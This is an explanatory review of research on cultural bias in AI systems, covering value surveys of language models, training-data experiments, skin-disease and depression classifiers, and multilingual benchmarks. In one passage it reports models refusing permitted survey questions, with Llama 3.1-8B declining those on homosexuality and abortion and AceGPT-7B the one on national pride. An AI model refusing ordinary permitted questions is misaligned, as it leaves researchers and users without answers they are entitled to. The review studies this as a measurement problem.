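A more basic problem with the benchmarks for every country is that two of the audit's labels don't match the survey questions. In the survey's seventh wave, question 45, which the audit uses for attitudes to divorce, is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Question 71, which it uses for attitudes to authority, is about confidence in the government. The audit's numbers fit these questions better than they fit the labels. If the numbers for divorce measured attitudes to divorce, Germans would be much less accepting of it than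 South Koreans.

The ratings of the advice don't depend on the benchmarks. Replies to American users averaged 4.23. Replies to Germans averaged between 4.10 and 4.40, depending on the kind of prompt, those to Japanese users between 3.50 and 3.90, and those to Indians around 3, the middle of the scale. The models that rated the replies had access to each user's country, which may have influenced their ratings. Still, the advice seems to vary with the user's country, though these benchmarks can't show whether it varies by the right amount.

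### How steady are the answers?

Researchers who survey people assume that respondents already have opinions and that small changes to the form won't alter them much. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether similar assumptions hold for five leading language models of the time.

They first tested stability on 180 opinion questions by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's full text instead of its number. Neither change alters a question's meaning, but the effects were often larger than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. They also had models judge pairs of job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to sound, for instance, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six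 cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues then tested whether a model that resembles a culture on a few matters will resemble it on others. They grouped 65 countries by the answers that models gave on their behalf, first using one or two of Hofstede's dimensions and then all six. The groupings from one or two dimensions matched the grouping from all six barely better than chance. The same was true when countries were grouped by real people's scores. This is therefore a limit of short questionnaires in general, including the ten questions behind the map.

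Their last test was steering, which means telling a model to answer as somebody from a particular country. The distance between a model's answers and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the distance between two countries' answers. Instructions that a program had optimised with examples of real answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, people from one country are on average a better guide to opinion in another country than a model told to answer as somebody from there. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since national figures average over many people while a model picks a single option. The result is also compatible with what Tao and colleagues found, because steering can move a model's answers closer to a country's and still leave them far away.

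Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. They too found unequal preferences when they forced the model to choose between lives in two countries, but when they offered "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it every time. This shows that the format of the question can determine the result. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no such preferences, because a neutral option may simply let a model avoid an awkward question.

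Nguyen and Ahmad applied similar doubts to the map in 2026, with twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia. They measured how much a model's answer to a question varied when they repeated the same prompt with different random seeds, and how much it varied over 30 wordings of the instruction. Then they compared this noise with how much the models differed from one another:

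noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over wordings) ÷ spread between models

The standard deviation of GPT-4o's answers on happiness was 0.32 when the question was repeated and 0.38 when it was reworded, and the standard deviation between models was 0.59. The ratio of this noise to the difference between models is (0.32 + 0.38) ÷ 0.59 = 1.19. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models, so asking the question once can't reliably distinguish that model from the others.

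Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio for 117 model-question pairs, and it was above 1 for 49 of them. The rule is strict. If the two kinds of noise are independent, researchers would usually combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which would lower the ratio in the happiness example to 0.84 and let it pass. Researchers who use the map also average over several wordings, which cancels some of the noise.

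Averaging does not remove the effect of tone, however. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote ten neutral, ten friendly and ten combative versions of the instruction, and calculated each model's average position for each tone. Mistral-7B moved by as much as 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. A position measured using only one tone may therefore reflect that tone.

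Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. These are among the questions on which societies differ most, so the answers are especially useful for this method, but they may become harder to get as developers train models to avoid controversial topics.

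In the formula, "signal" means the spread between models, not the distance between models and people. Suppose twelve models all rate the justifiability of homosexuality between 9.8 and 10, while the average in some country is 3. If the spread between the models is 0.1 and the noise in each model's answers is 0.2, the ratio is 2, a clear failure, even though every model is about seven points above that country's average. A high ratio is a reason to distrust fine distinctions between models, but the models may still share a large lean.

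Nguyen and Ahmad found that, under the neutral tone, all ten models they could place fell in the self-expressive half of the map. The models' average position was 0.39 units from the average that Tao and colleagues had found for GPT models.

### Is the lean in the survey or in the data?

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that this shared lean comes less from the training data than from how researchers give models the survey. They reason that if the data were responsible, models trained on more Chinese or Arabic text should move towards China or the Arab countries. The Qwen2.5 models, trained on a great deal of Chinese text, stayed on the self-expressive side. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place AceGPT because of its refusals. When they filled in the missing answer with the scale's midpoint, purely as an illustration, AceGPT was near East Asia and Eastern Europe.

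The weakness in this argument is that adding text in a local language does not replace the Western text. AceGPT's developers, for example, added Arabic training to an existing model. Shahid argues that any model able to use English learns from text dominated by Western writing and adopts its assumptions, wherever the developer is. On this view, ERNIE Bot reflected Chinese norms because its data were more isolated from the Western web than the data of the Indic models, which did not reflect Indian norms.

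Agarwal and colleagues find some support for this in the technical reports on Indic models. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English example instructions into Hindi and added little original Hindi text. A model trained this way gets Hindi words with largely American content. But Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have pretrained from scratch, also leaned towards the United States.

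Shahid's own test is less convincing. It compared how GPT-4 and Falcon3-7B, a model from Abu Dhabi trained partly on Arabic text, discuss the Middle East. Another language model scored each conversation from 0 to 3 for features such as treating Western theories as neutral and people in the region as passive. Falcon3 did worse, scoring 2.18 to GPT-4's 1.73, but it is also a much smaller model.

The survey alone can't explain why all ten models fall in one half of the map, because the same ten questions spread 88 countries across it. Something about the models or the instructions they get must also contribute. One possible cause is that Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English. But when Agarwal and colleagues put the Pew questions to Indic models in Hindi, the answers moved towards Indian opinion by only about 6 percent of the maximum possible. Another possible cause is post-training, which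 may lead any model to give tolerant answers regardless of its earlier training data.

The data explanation seems more plausible than Nguyen and Ahmad allow, but nobody can confirm it by surveying finished models, because these differ in their data, size, developers and post-training all at once.

### Should a model match average opinion?

All these studies measure how far a model's answers are from a population's, but a closer match is not necessarily better. For example, a model that matched Indian opinion on the question about military rule would recommend military rule about half the time.

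In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested whether cultural representation conflicts with human rights. Five models answered the World Values Survey, and three language models judged whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Asked whether it is ever justified for a man to beat his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91 percent of New Zealanders but only 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. Some models agreed that a husband should always know where his wife is.

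Zhou and colleagues conclude that models with less WEIRD answers violate human rights more often, but their figures support this only loosely. BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, had the highest rate of violations (15.6 percent), and GPT-4 had the lowest (11.9 percent). But GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD, and Qwen, one of the least, had nearly the same rate (13.9 and 14.0 percent). When the judging models used the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration instead, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate (16.7 percent), above both BLOOM (14.2) and Qwen (13.7). The judging models also disagreed with human reviewers on about 9 percent of a sample, more than the difference between any two of the five models.

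Even if the correlation is weak, a model can't both match majority opinion and respect a wife's rights in a country where most people accept wife-beating in some circumstances. The designers of the Indian pregnancy service MATRI listed domestic violence as a danger to act on, and a poll showing that many people tolerate it would not have justified removing it.

A model can also come close to a country's average answer while matching the answers of few people who live there. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's test, Gemma 3 rated the importance of God at 7 for nearly everybody. The American average is 6.7, but 39 percent of Americans answered 10, and many of the rest answered 1.

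Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, whose work Agarwal and colleagues discuss, describe three alternatives, which they call forms of pluralism. A model can set out the range of reasonable views in each answer, adopt the view a user asks for, or give different answers in the same proportions as the population does. Matching those proportions is necessary for simulating a poll, but it would be a strange basis for advice, because two women with the same problem could get opposite answers by chance.

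Presenting several views works better for many personal questions, though someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. Adopting the user's own view respects her choice, as long as the model learns it from her and doesn't infer it from her nationality. The newly married woman in the dilemma has already said she doesn't want to give up her career. If most people in her country think a wife should, advice closer to the national average would support her husband and both families against her.

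## Experiments that change the training data

Unlike a survey of finished models, an experiment can isolate the effect of a model's training data. Researchers train several models of the same design for the same length of time and change only the data. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, and careful researchers repeat each run to measure this random variation. If models trained on different data differ by clearly more than that, the difference comes from the data.

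Running these experiments at full size is very expensive, so most experiments come from large companies or use small models. They also tend to change many features of the data at once, so finding out which feature matters requires further comparisons.

### What an English-only filter does

In *No Filter*, one of the cleanest examples, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained models that match images with text. One half of such a model turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for text. Training makes the two lists more similar when the text is the image's own caption and less similar when it belongs to another image. To name the object in a new photo, the model compares the photo's numbers with those of each possible label and picks the closest match. Developers usually gather captioned images from the web and keep only those with English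 captions.

Pouget and colleagues made three versions of a large web collection. The first had only images with English captions. The second had images from everywhere, with captions in their original languages. The third had the same images as the second, with all captions machine-translated into English. The team trained three models on each version, each on 10 billion image-caption pairs.

Translating the captions into English helps separate the effect of new content from the effect of new languages. Dropping an English-only filter adds both at once, and a model might get worse at English labels simply because it was trained on less English. A model trained on translated captions gets as much English as the filtered model, so any difference between them comes mainly from what the pictures show and what people wrote about them.

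The table gives the percentage of images that each kind of model labelled correctly.

| Test | English only | Global, original captions | Global, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.84 | 46.18 | 49.46 |
| Household items in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.52 | 48.82 | 49.96 |
| Everyday objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.82 | 92.00 | 92.84 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.30 | 69.09 | 69.96 |
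| ImageNet | 70.36 | 66.81 | 68.23 |

Training on global data with translated captions raised landmark accuracy by 5.62 points. The English-only model tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. For example, it identified the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower, and the cathedral of São Paulo as a basilica in Montreal. Scores on the other three cultural tests rose by between one and two points, more than chance would explain.

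More than half of the landmark gain appeared only after translation, and on household items the model with original captions barely beat the filtered one. But the labels in these tests are in English, which puts a multilingual model at a disadvantage and may hide what it learned from foreign images. Pouget and colleagues therefore also tested the image half alone. They gave a simple classifier a few photos from each country and had it guess where new photos came from. They found that the foreign images had taught the models a good deal about places, whatever language the captions were in. With 25 GeoDE photos per country, the classifier was right 23 percent of the time using the English-only model's image half and 37 percent of the time using either global model's.

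Dollar Street also records each household's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9 percent of the items in the poorest homes (under about $200 a month) and 62.4 percent in the richest (about $2,000 or more), a gap of 32.5 points. With global data and translated captions, the gap was 27.4 points, so the filter accounts for about five of the 32.5 points. The test's labels may explain part of the rest, because the test sorts Dollar Street's items into categories taken from ImageNet, and a poor family's stove may look little like the stoves that defined the category.

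### Why the usual benchmarks reward the filter

When Pouget and colleagues replaced the English-only data with the translated global data, scores fell by 2.13 points on ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for recognising objects, and by about five points on COCO, a benchmark for matching photos with captions. Both benchmarks consist mostly of photos from a few Western countries. With the total amount of training fixed, each added picture, such as one of a market in Lagos, replaces another that often looks more like the benchmark photos.

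A developer who tries both kinds of data and keeps whichever scores higher on ImageNet will therefore keep the filter, even if nobody intends to leave out the rest of the world. The two claims about culture and AI are logically separate, but in a case like this the framing of the problem, through the choice of benchmark, is part of the reason the data are narrow.

Adding languages to the test doesn't necessarily help. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 images from each of 36 language regions, with captions by native speakers. The three kinds of model did about equally well on it when the captions were in English or translated into English. Pouget and colleagues looked through the images and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of the non-Western ones. Of the 100 images from the Arab world, 12 showed cars.

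They also tried to get good scores on both kinds of test by changing the order or the mixture of the data. "Global" here means images from around the world with translated captions.

| Training data | Landmarks (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.84 | 70.36 |
| Global, then English for the last sixth | 45.91 | 70.33 |
| Equal mixture throughout | 48.31 | 69.67 |
| English, then global for the last third | 49.22 | 68.36 |
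| Global only | 49.46 | 68.23 |

Global pretraining followed by English fine-tuning matched the English-only model on ImageNet and beat it by two points on landmarks. Pouget and colleagues recommend this method to developers who need good scores on the standard benchmarks, but it keeps only a little over a third of the landmark gain from global pretraining alone. An equal mixture of global and English data keeps about four-fifths of that gain and loses 0.7 points on ImageNet, though it requires training a new model from scratch, which takes more than 12 times as much compute as a short round of fine-tuning.

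The data a model is trained on last seems to matter a great deal. In Pouget and colleagues' landmark results, a model given global data only in the last third of its training scored 49.22, which is within the normal variation between runs of the score for global data alone. On landmarks, at least, their figures don't support their claim that models pretrained on English stay behind on the cultural tests even after fine-tuning on global data.

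### A hundred billion examples

If leaving out foreign images does harm, including more of them might help further. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, collected 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as in the largest collections reported before, without filtering them by language or quality. They then drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so those with the smallest sample saw each pair 100 times and those with the full set saw each pair once. The experiment therefore compares variety with repetition, with the same amount of training.

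Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion different image-text pairs made no significant difference on the Western benchmarks. The largest model's error rate on ImageNet fell from 25.6 to 24.9 percent, while the error rate for finding the caption of a COCO photo rose from 42.0 to 42.5 percent. Scores on the cultural tests improved significantly. For example, a mid-sized model's accuracy at guessing the country of a Dollar Street photo rose from 35.9 to 41.7 percent.

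The samples were random, so each language and country had the same share of all three, and only the amounts differed. Text in Telugu, which more than 80 million people in India speak, made up 0.036 percent of the data, or about 3.6 million pairs in the middle-sized sample and 36 million in the full set. The models got much better at Telugu with the larger amount, so a tiny share of a huge collection can be enough to learn from.

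A language's share of the data still matters, however. Seven languages with little data, including Hindi, Swahili and Telugu, together made up about 0.8 percent of the collection. When Wang and colleagues raised each to 1 percent by repeating its examples, results improved a lot in those languages and fell slightly in the others.

The gains were larger for guessing where a photo was taken than for recognising what was in it. For the largest model, errors on landmarks fell by 1.3 points and errors on household items by 1.2. Recognition is the useful skill for someone in Lilongwe who wants an app to identify an item in her kitchen.

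Wang and colleagues report that the larger data set also reduced disparities in accuracy. The gap between world regions shrank for all three sizes of model, but the income gap on Dollar Street hardly changed. It went from 29.9 to 29.0 points for the smallest model, from 29.8 to 30.4 for the middle one and from 33.0 to 32.1 for the largest. The models also associated a random ImageNet picture with the label "male" rather than "female" about 85 percent of the time, regardless of how much data they were trained on. Adding more data from the same web gives a model more examples of rare things, but it also repeats whatever slant the web already has.

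Quality filters can also narrow the data. Many developers discard pairs whose caption doesn't seem to fit the picture, using an existing image-text model whose measure of fit depends on its own training data. Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English pairs filtered this way with a random sample of the same number of English pairs. The filtered data gave better results on the Western benchmarks and worse results on cultural diversity. Both sets were in English, so language can't explain the difference.

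### Where a chatbot gets its opinions

Models might acquire values differently from knowledge, such as how to recognise a tower. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied at which stage of post-training a language model takes on its opinions. They started with four models that had only been pretrained, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and saved copies at regular intervals during post-training.

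To measure the models' opinions, they took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, from a collection with contributors in 75 countries. Each saved copy answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. A model's stance is the average of these estimates. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent.

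The supervised fine-tuning experiments compared two popular data sets. WildChat consists of real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model known for cautious answers. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that another language model wrote. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the model reached that level in the first 9 percent of the training. Training on Alpaca hardly made the same model more neutral, but raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15. These shifts matched the data sets, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. The data sets' makers wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also changed the opinions the model expressed.

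The next stage, preference training, usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues used three training methods and two standard collections of paired answers, with one answer in each pair preferred and the other rejected. Most of the shifts were small, though calling them "minimal", as the paper does, slightly understates them. One method, SimPO, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18, more than Alpaca had.

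The preferred and rejected answers in these collections mostly take the same position and differ in style, tone or length, so a model can't learn much from them about which position to take. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a value and the other opposed it. The results depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, pushed a model strongly towards a position it already favoured and partway towards one it didn't. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, left the stance on immigration almost unchanged. Preference training can therefore change a model's values when the paired answers take opposing positions, which they seldom do in the data developers commonly use.

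Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mixture of opinions directly. They took questions from American polls on which the majorities of two groups disagree, for example Democrats and Republicans, and built 11 training sets in which the first group's answers made up 0 percent, 10 percent and so on up to 100 percent. After training, they calculated a score for each model:

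agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

If 70 percent of the training answers come from Democrats and the model then agrees with Democrats 85 percent of the time, the training has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. All the training methods amplified the imbalance on questions that the training had covered in different wording. This also held when Liu and colleagues looked at the probabilities of all the answers, so it happened not only because a model that always gives its most probable answer turns a slight lean into a firm one. Having the models reason before answering brought their opinions closer to the mixture in the data. On questions that the training had not covered, the models still moved towards the majority, but by less.

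A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data could bring a model back to the middle from any starting point. DPO on balanced data left a one-sided model close to where it was. These experiments concern groups within the United States, and a model might not move as easily between, say, American and Malawian views of marriage. Still, they suggest that the developers of a regional model can change its opinions by writing new example answers, and that a later round of preference training such as DPO is a poor substitute.

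Liu and colleagues also had slanted models answer mathematics problems and other questions that contained no opinion polls, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the slant. A developer in India who uses an American model to write arithmetic solutions for training a Hindi-language AI tutor may therefore import some of that model's opinions. This may be one more reason why regional models often keep Western values.

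### What pretraining leaves behind

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately excluded pretraining from their study. Their results show that fine-tuning can quickly change a model's stance, but not how much pretraining shapes that stance beforehand or how much of its influence remains afterward.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, kept the later training data the same and changed the starting model. They studied reward models, which are language models trained further on people's preferences and then used to score another model's answers. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Google's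 Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

The same difference appeared in the two companies' models before any post-training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Removing most of it took about 100,000 preferences or more. A pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on over 630,000 preferences still showed a striking gap, though their training method may have helped to preserve it.

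This is good evidence that values from before post-training can outlast it, but weaker evidence about culture. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, and they differ in design as well as data, so the experiment doesn't show which texts, if any, made Llama prefer freedom. Reward models built on the Chinese model Qwen leaned towards relationships even more than Gemma's did, but because Gemma is American, this is not clear support for the idea that Chinese models are more collectivist.

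*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven models that had only been pretrained. In all of them, the internal numbers already differed between five kinds of moral language. Post-training strengthened or weakened these distinctions but didn't create them. The paper's minimum standard for a distinction was not far above chance, and a model that can distinguish language about loyalty from other language doesn't necessarily value loyalty.

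Later training can weaken values that a model learned earlier. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model that had received extra training on texts about compassion, using either general helpful answers or programming data. The model trained on programming scored 32 points higher than the one trained on helpful answers on English questions about the treatment of animals, and 26 points higher on questions in other languages, even though all the fine-tuning data were in English. Fine-tuning only in English can evidently change how a model answers people who write in other languages.

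### Tracing answers to the pages behind them

None of these studies connects a cultural answer to particular pretraining texts. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They used OLMo-7B, whose developers have published its training data in searchable form. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 nationalities and similar groups, and did the same for clothing.

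For each food or garment, they searched the training data for documents that mention it close to the name of a culture and don't mostly discuss other cultures. They divided the number of these documents by the total number that mention the item. If the result for one culture was far higher than for the others, they counted the item as memorised for that culture. Miso soup was memorised for Japan, for example, but chicken wasn't memorised for any culture.

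The more documents mentioned a culture, the more items the model had memorised for it, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised items. When the model had no memorised items for a culture, it often gave generic items or items from a better-documented culture. For example, it sometimes gave kimonos as clothing for South Koreans. Generic items made up 79 percent of the answers on food and 91 percent of those on clothing. Nearly all the generic garments, such as jeans and shirts, appeared in the training data at least a thousand times as often as the memorised ones.

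Li and colleagues didn't change the data, so their result is a correlation, and part of it follows from how they define memorisation. An item counts as memorised only if documents tie it to the culture, which is less likely when the culture has few documents. Jeans may also be the right answer, since many people's neighbours wear them. The study still offers a plausible explanation of how the number of pages affects a model's answers, and it fits the results of *No Filter*, where the researchers did change the data. A decisive test would be to add documents about a neglected culture, retrain the model and check whether its answers change.

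### Skin disease and missing pictures

A medical model that is less accurate for some patients can delay their treatment. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested skin-disease classifiers on photographs of varied skin tones, with diagnoses that pathologists had confirmed. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, the classifiers did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and fine-tuning them on suitable images reduced the gap.

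Because only the classifiers' data changed, the improvement is evidence that they had lacked examples. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* (2021) raised the possibility that diseases are also harder for image models to tell apart on dark skin, even with equal numbers of pictures. If that were the main reason, the disadvantage should always fall on people with darker skin, but *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, another review, describes a classifier trained mainly on East Asian patients that did poorly on White Americans.

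The problem has persisted beyond the classifiers that Daneshjou tested. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, found that classifiers' AUROC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing, so a difference of 0.07 is substantial.

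Training pictures can also differ from a clinic's patients in ways other than skin tone. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes an analysis of a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm's accuracy fell from 82.0 percent on images similar to its training data to 58.8 percent on a set chosen to resemble real clinics more closely. The algorithm had particular difficulty with diagnoses missing from the training data. Even a data set perfectly balanced by skin tone could leave most of that problem in place.

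Checking the balance of skin types is difficult. In one assessment of skin data sets, only 2.1 percent of the images had a label for skin type. The usual label is the Fitzpatrick scale. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes that the scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone and that researchers have questioned how consistently people apply it. The review also notes that Daneshjou's collection, Diverse Dermatology Images, is small for a medical imaging data set.

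### Depression and posts that may not show it

More data from the neglected group did not help in a study of detecting depression. Psychologists have long known that depressed people say "I" and "me" more often than other people, and companies and researchers hope to detect depression cheaply from what people write online. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether such detection works equally well for Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 people, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender. The participants answered a standard depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts.

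White participants with more severe depression used "I" more, but this relationship did not appear among Black participants, who used "I" more overall. Of 23 groups of negative words that were associated with depression in the whole sample, five were associated with it only among White participants, including words about worthlessness and not belonging.

Rai and colleagues then trained models to predict each person's questionnaire score from their posts, one on White participants and another on a similar amount of writing by Black participants. They tested each model on people from both groups whose posts it had not trained on. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

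| Model trained on posts by | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

A correlation of 0.392 means that the predictions account for about 15 percent of the variation in people's scores, which is modest, but a correlation of 0.126 means they account for less than 2 percent. The model trained on Black users' posts did no better for Black participants than the model trained on White users' posts, which suggests that a shortage of posts by Black users was not the only problem. The model trained on Black users' posts also seemed to do better for White participants than for Black ones, though with about 434 people in each group that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between 0.392 and 0.126 is far too large to be due to chance. Models that used an older language model,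 BERT, to represent the posts showed the same pattern.

One explanation from Rai and colleagues is that depression may not show in Black people's language. In a published reply, *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School objects that Facebook is very public, so people who expect prejudice may keep signs of mental illness for private conversations, text messages or therapy. He adds that newer language models were trained on far more text than BERT and may detect signs it missed, and that Black Americans differ greatly from one another.

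Rai and colleagues had already acknowledged that other signs, such as tone of voice or speed of speech, might work better. Rai also told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, that stigma might keep the signs off social media, or that models might need more data to learn the patterns in Black people's writing. The last possibility is hard to rule out with so few participants. But the same small amount of data was enough to find a pattern among White participants, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the result unless the pattern among Black users is fainter or more varied.

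Later work has not settled the matter. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, published in August 2026, still calls the racial difference "emerging evidence". A Korean study from December 2025, *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, found no link between saying "I" and the severity of depression. Korean speakers often leave pronouns out, which makes counting them less useful, but the result may also be due to all the patients having bipolar disorder. Words for negative emotions were associated with depression in Korean, so some signs may carry over between languages even where pronouns don't.

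The skin and depression studies suggest different remedies. Dermatologists can see a disease on dark skin, so pictures of it contain the information a classifier needs, and the classifiers improved when they were trained on such pictures. Facebook posts may reveal little about depression in Black users. If so, they are a poor proxy for it, much as spending on a patient can be a poor proxy for illness, and collecting another million posts would probably help little. A company would do better to try interviews, private messages or recorded speech.

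Before they spend money on more data, developers can check for this problem by training a model only on data from the group the existing model serves badly, as Rai and colleagues did, and seeing whether accuracy for that group rises. A clear rise would suggest that data were missing. If nothing changes, the sample may still be too small, but somebody should ask people in that group how they talk about being depressed, and to whom.

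## Test scores across languages and regions

The depression study tested each model on two groups of people who write in the same language. Many more studies test one model in many languages. Researchers can get a test in a new language in two ways.

One way to compare a model's performance across languages is to translate an existing test, usually an English one, so that every language has the same questions. If a model scores 93 percent in English and 85 percent in Chichewa, either the language or the translation explains the difference. But the questions still reflect what English-speaking test-writers thought was worth asking.

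The other way to test a model in Chichewa is to have Chichewa speakers write the questions. They can cover what people in Malawi know and need. But the scores are harder to compare across languages, since a model may do worse on the Chichewa test than on an English one only because its questions are harder.

*Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday common sense built by more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries, has a locally written part and a translated part. Speakers of 136 languages and dialects wrote the local questions directly in their own language, and about 60 percent of these depend on local food, customs or other local knowledge. For the translated part, two English speakers avoided local customs by writing questions on topics such as how objects behave or how to count them, and contributors translated 103 of these into 131 languages and dialects.

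The local part has only 100 questions per language. A score of 90 percent therefore has a margin of error of about six points either way, and small differences between models or languages mean little.

### American questions in 42 languages

Among translated tests, developers most often report a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2020. Its questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and come from English sources. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) checked how many of the questions require knowledge of a particular culture or place.

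Two hundred annotators read 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three people reading each question. They marked whether a correct answer depended on knowing a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators chose the same one of these three labels. In total, 792 questions, or 28 percent, met this threshold.

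Among the questions about a region, 64.5 percent concerned North America and 20.4 percent Europe. Among those about a culture, 86.5 percent concerned Western culture, 4 percent South Asian and 1.1 percent African. Nearly three-quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. In the section on moral scenarios, the model is instructed to judge by "moral standards in the US", so the Hindi translation still tests knowledge of American morals.

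Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models from 2024 in each language, first on all the annotated questions and then on the two subsets. The culturally sensitive questions produced an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, compared with 3.4 for the rest. They conclude that cultural content distorts the rankings.

Some of this difference comes from the sizes of the two subsets. The culturally neutral questions make up 72 percent of the full set, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the overall one, while a ranking based on the smaller, culturally sensitive subset is noisier. More than half of the sensitive questions also come from the humanities, so a model that is good at history will rise in that ranking. The count of questions is better evidence than the rankings, and it shows that a developer who chooses a model for Hindi speakers by its translated MMLU score is partly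 choosing it for its knowledge of the United States.

Annotators marked only 19 of the 350 medical questions as culturally sensitive, and none of the clinical knowledge questions. That is reasonable for a question about the bones of the hand, but the right answers to many of the questions patients ask depend on where they live.

### One message, two right answers

Suppose a person with a fever and chills asks a health service what is wrong. Suppose also that chills are three times as common in fevers caused by malaria as in other fevers. A doctor can combine this with the local disease rate:

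odds of malaria given chills = odds of malaria before considering chills × 3

In a town where malaria causes 30 percent of fevers, the odds of malaria start at 3 to 7 and rise to 9 to 7, a probability of 56 percent. In a city where it causes one fever in a thousand, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 3 to 999, a probability of 0.3 percent. The person in the town needs a malaria test today, but the person in the city probably doesn't unless she has recently travelled.

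Treatment also varies by country, because health ministries choose standard drugs according to price, supply and local drug resistance. A model that follows an American guideline may recommend a drug that the nearest clinic doesn't stock or that no longer works in that area. Translated exams with a single correct answer per question can't reveal this problem, and a model that adapts its answer to the patient's country may even lose marks.

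TRINDS, an early test that accounted for location, has 106 questions on tropical and infectious diseases. According to *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), its makers listed each disease's general and specific symptoms, the places where it is common, and risk factors such as sleeping without a mosquito net. From these they invented 52 patients, each with a different disease.

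Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, expanded the set to more than 11,000 prompts by varying the patients' details and the wording. They found that models did better when prompts included information such as the patient's location, gender and risk factors. Those models' scores are now out of date, but the finding is still useful because a phone service can ask a user where she lives before it answers.

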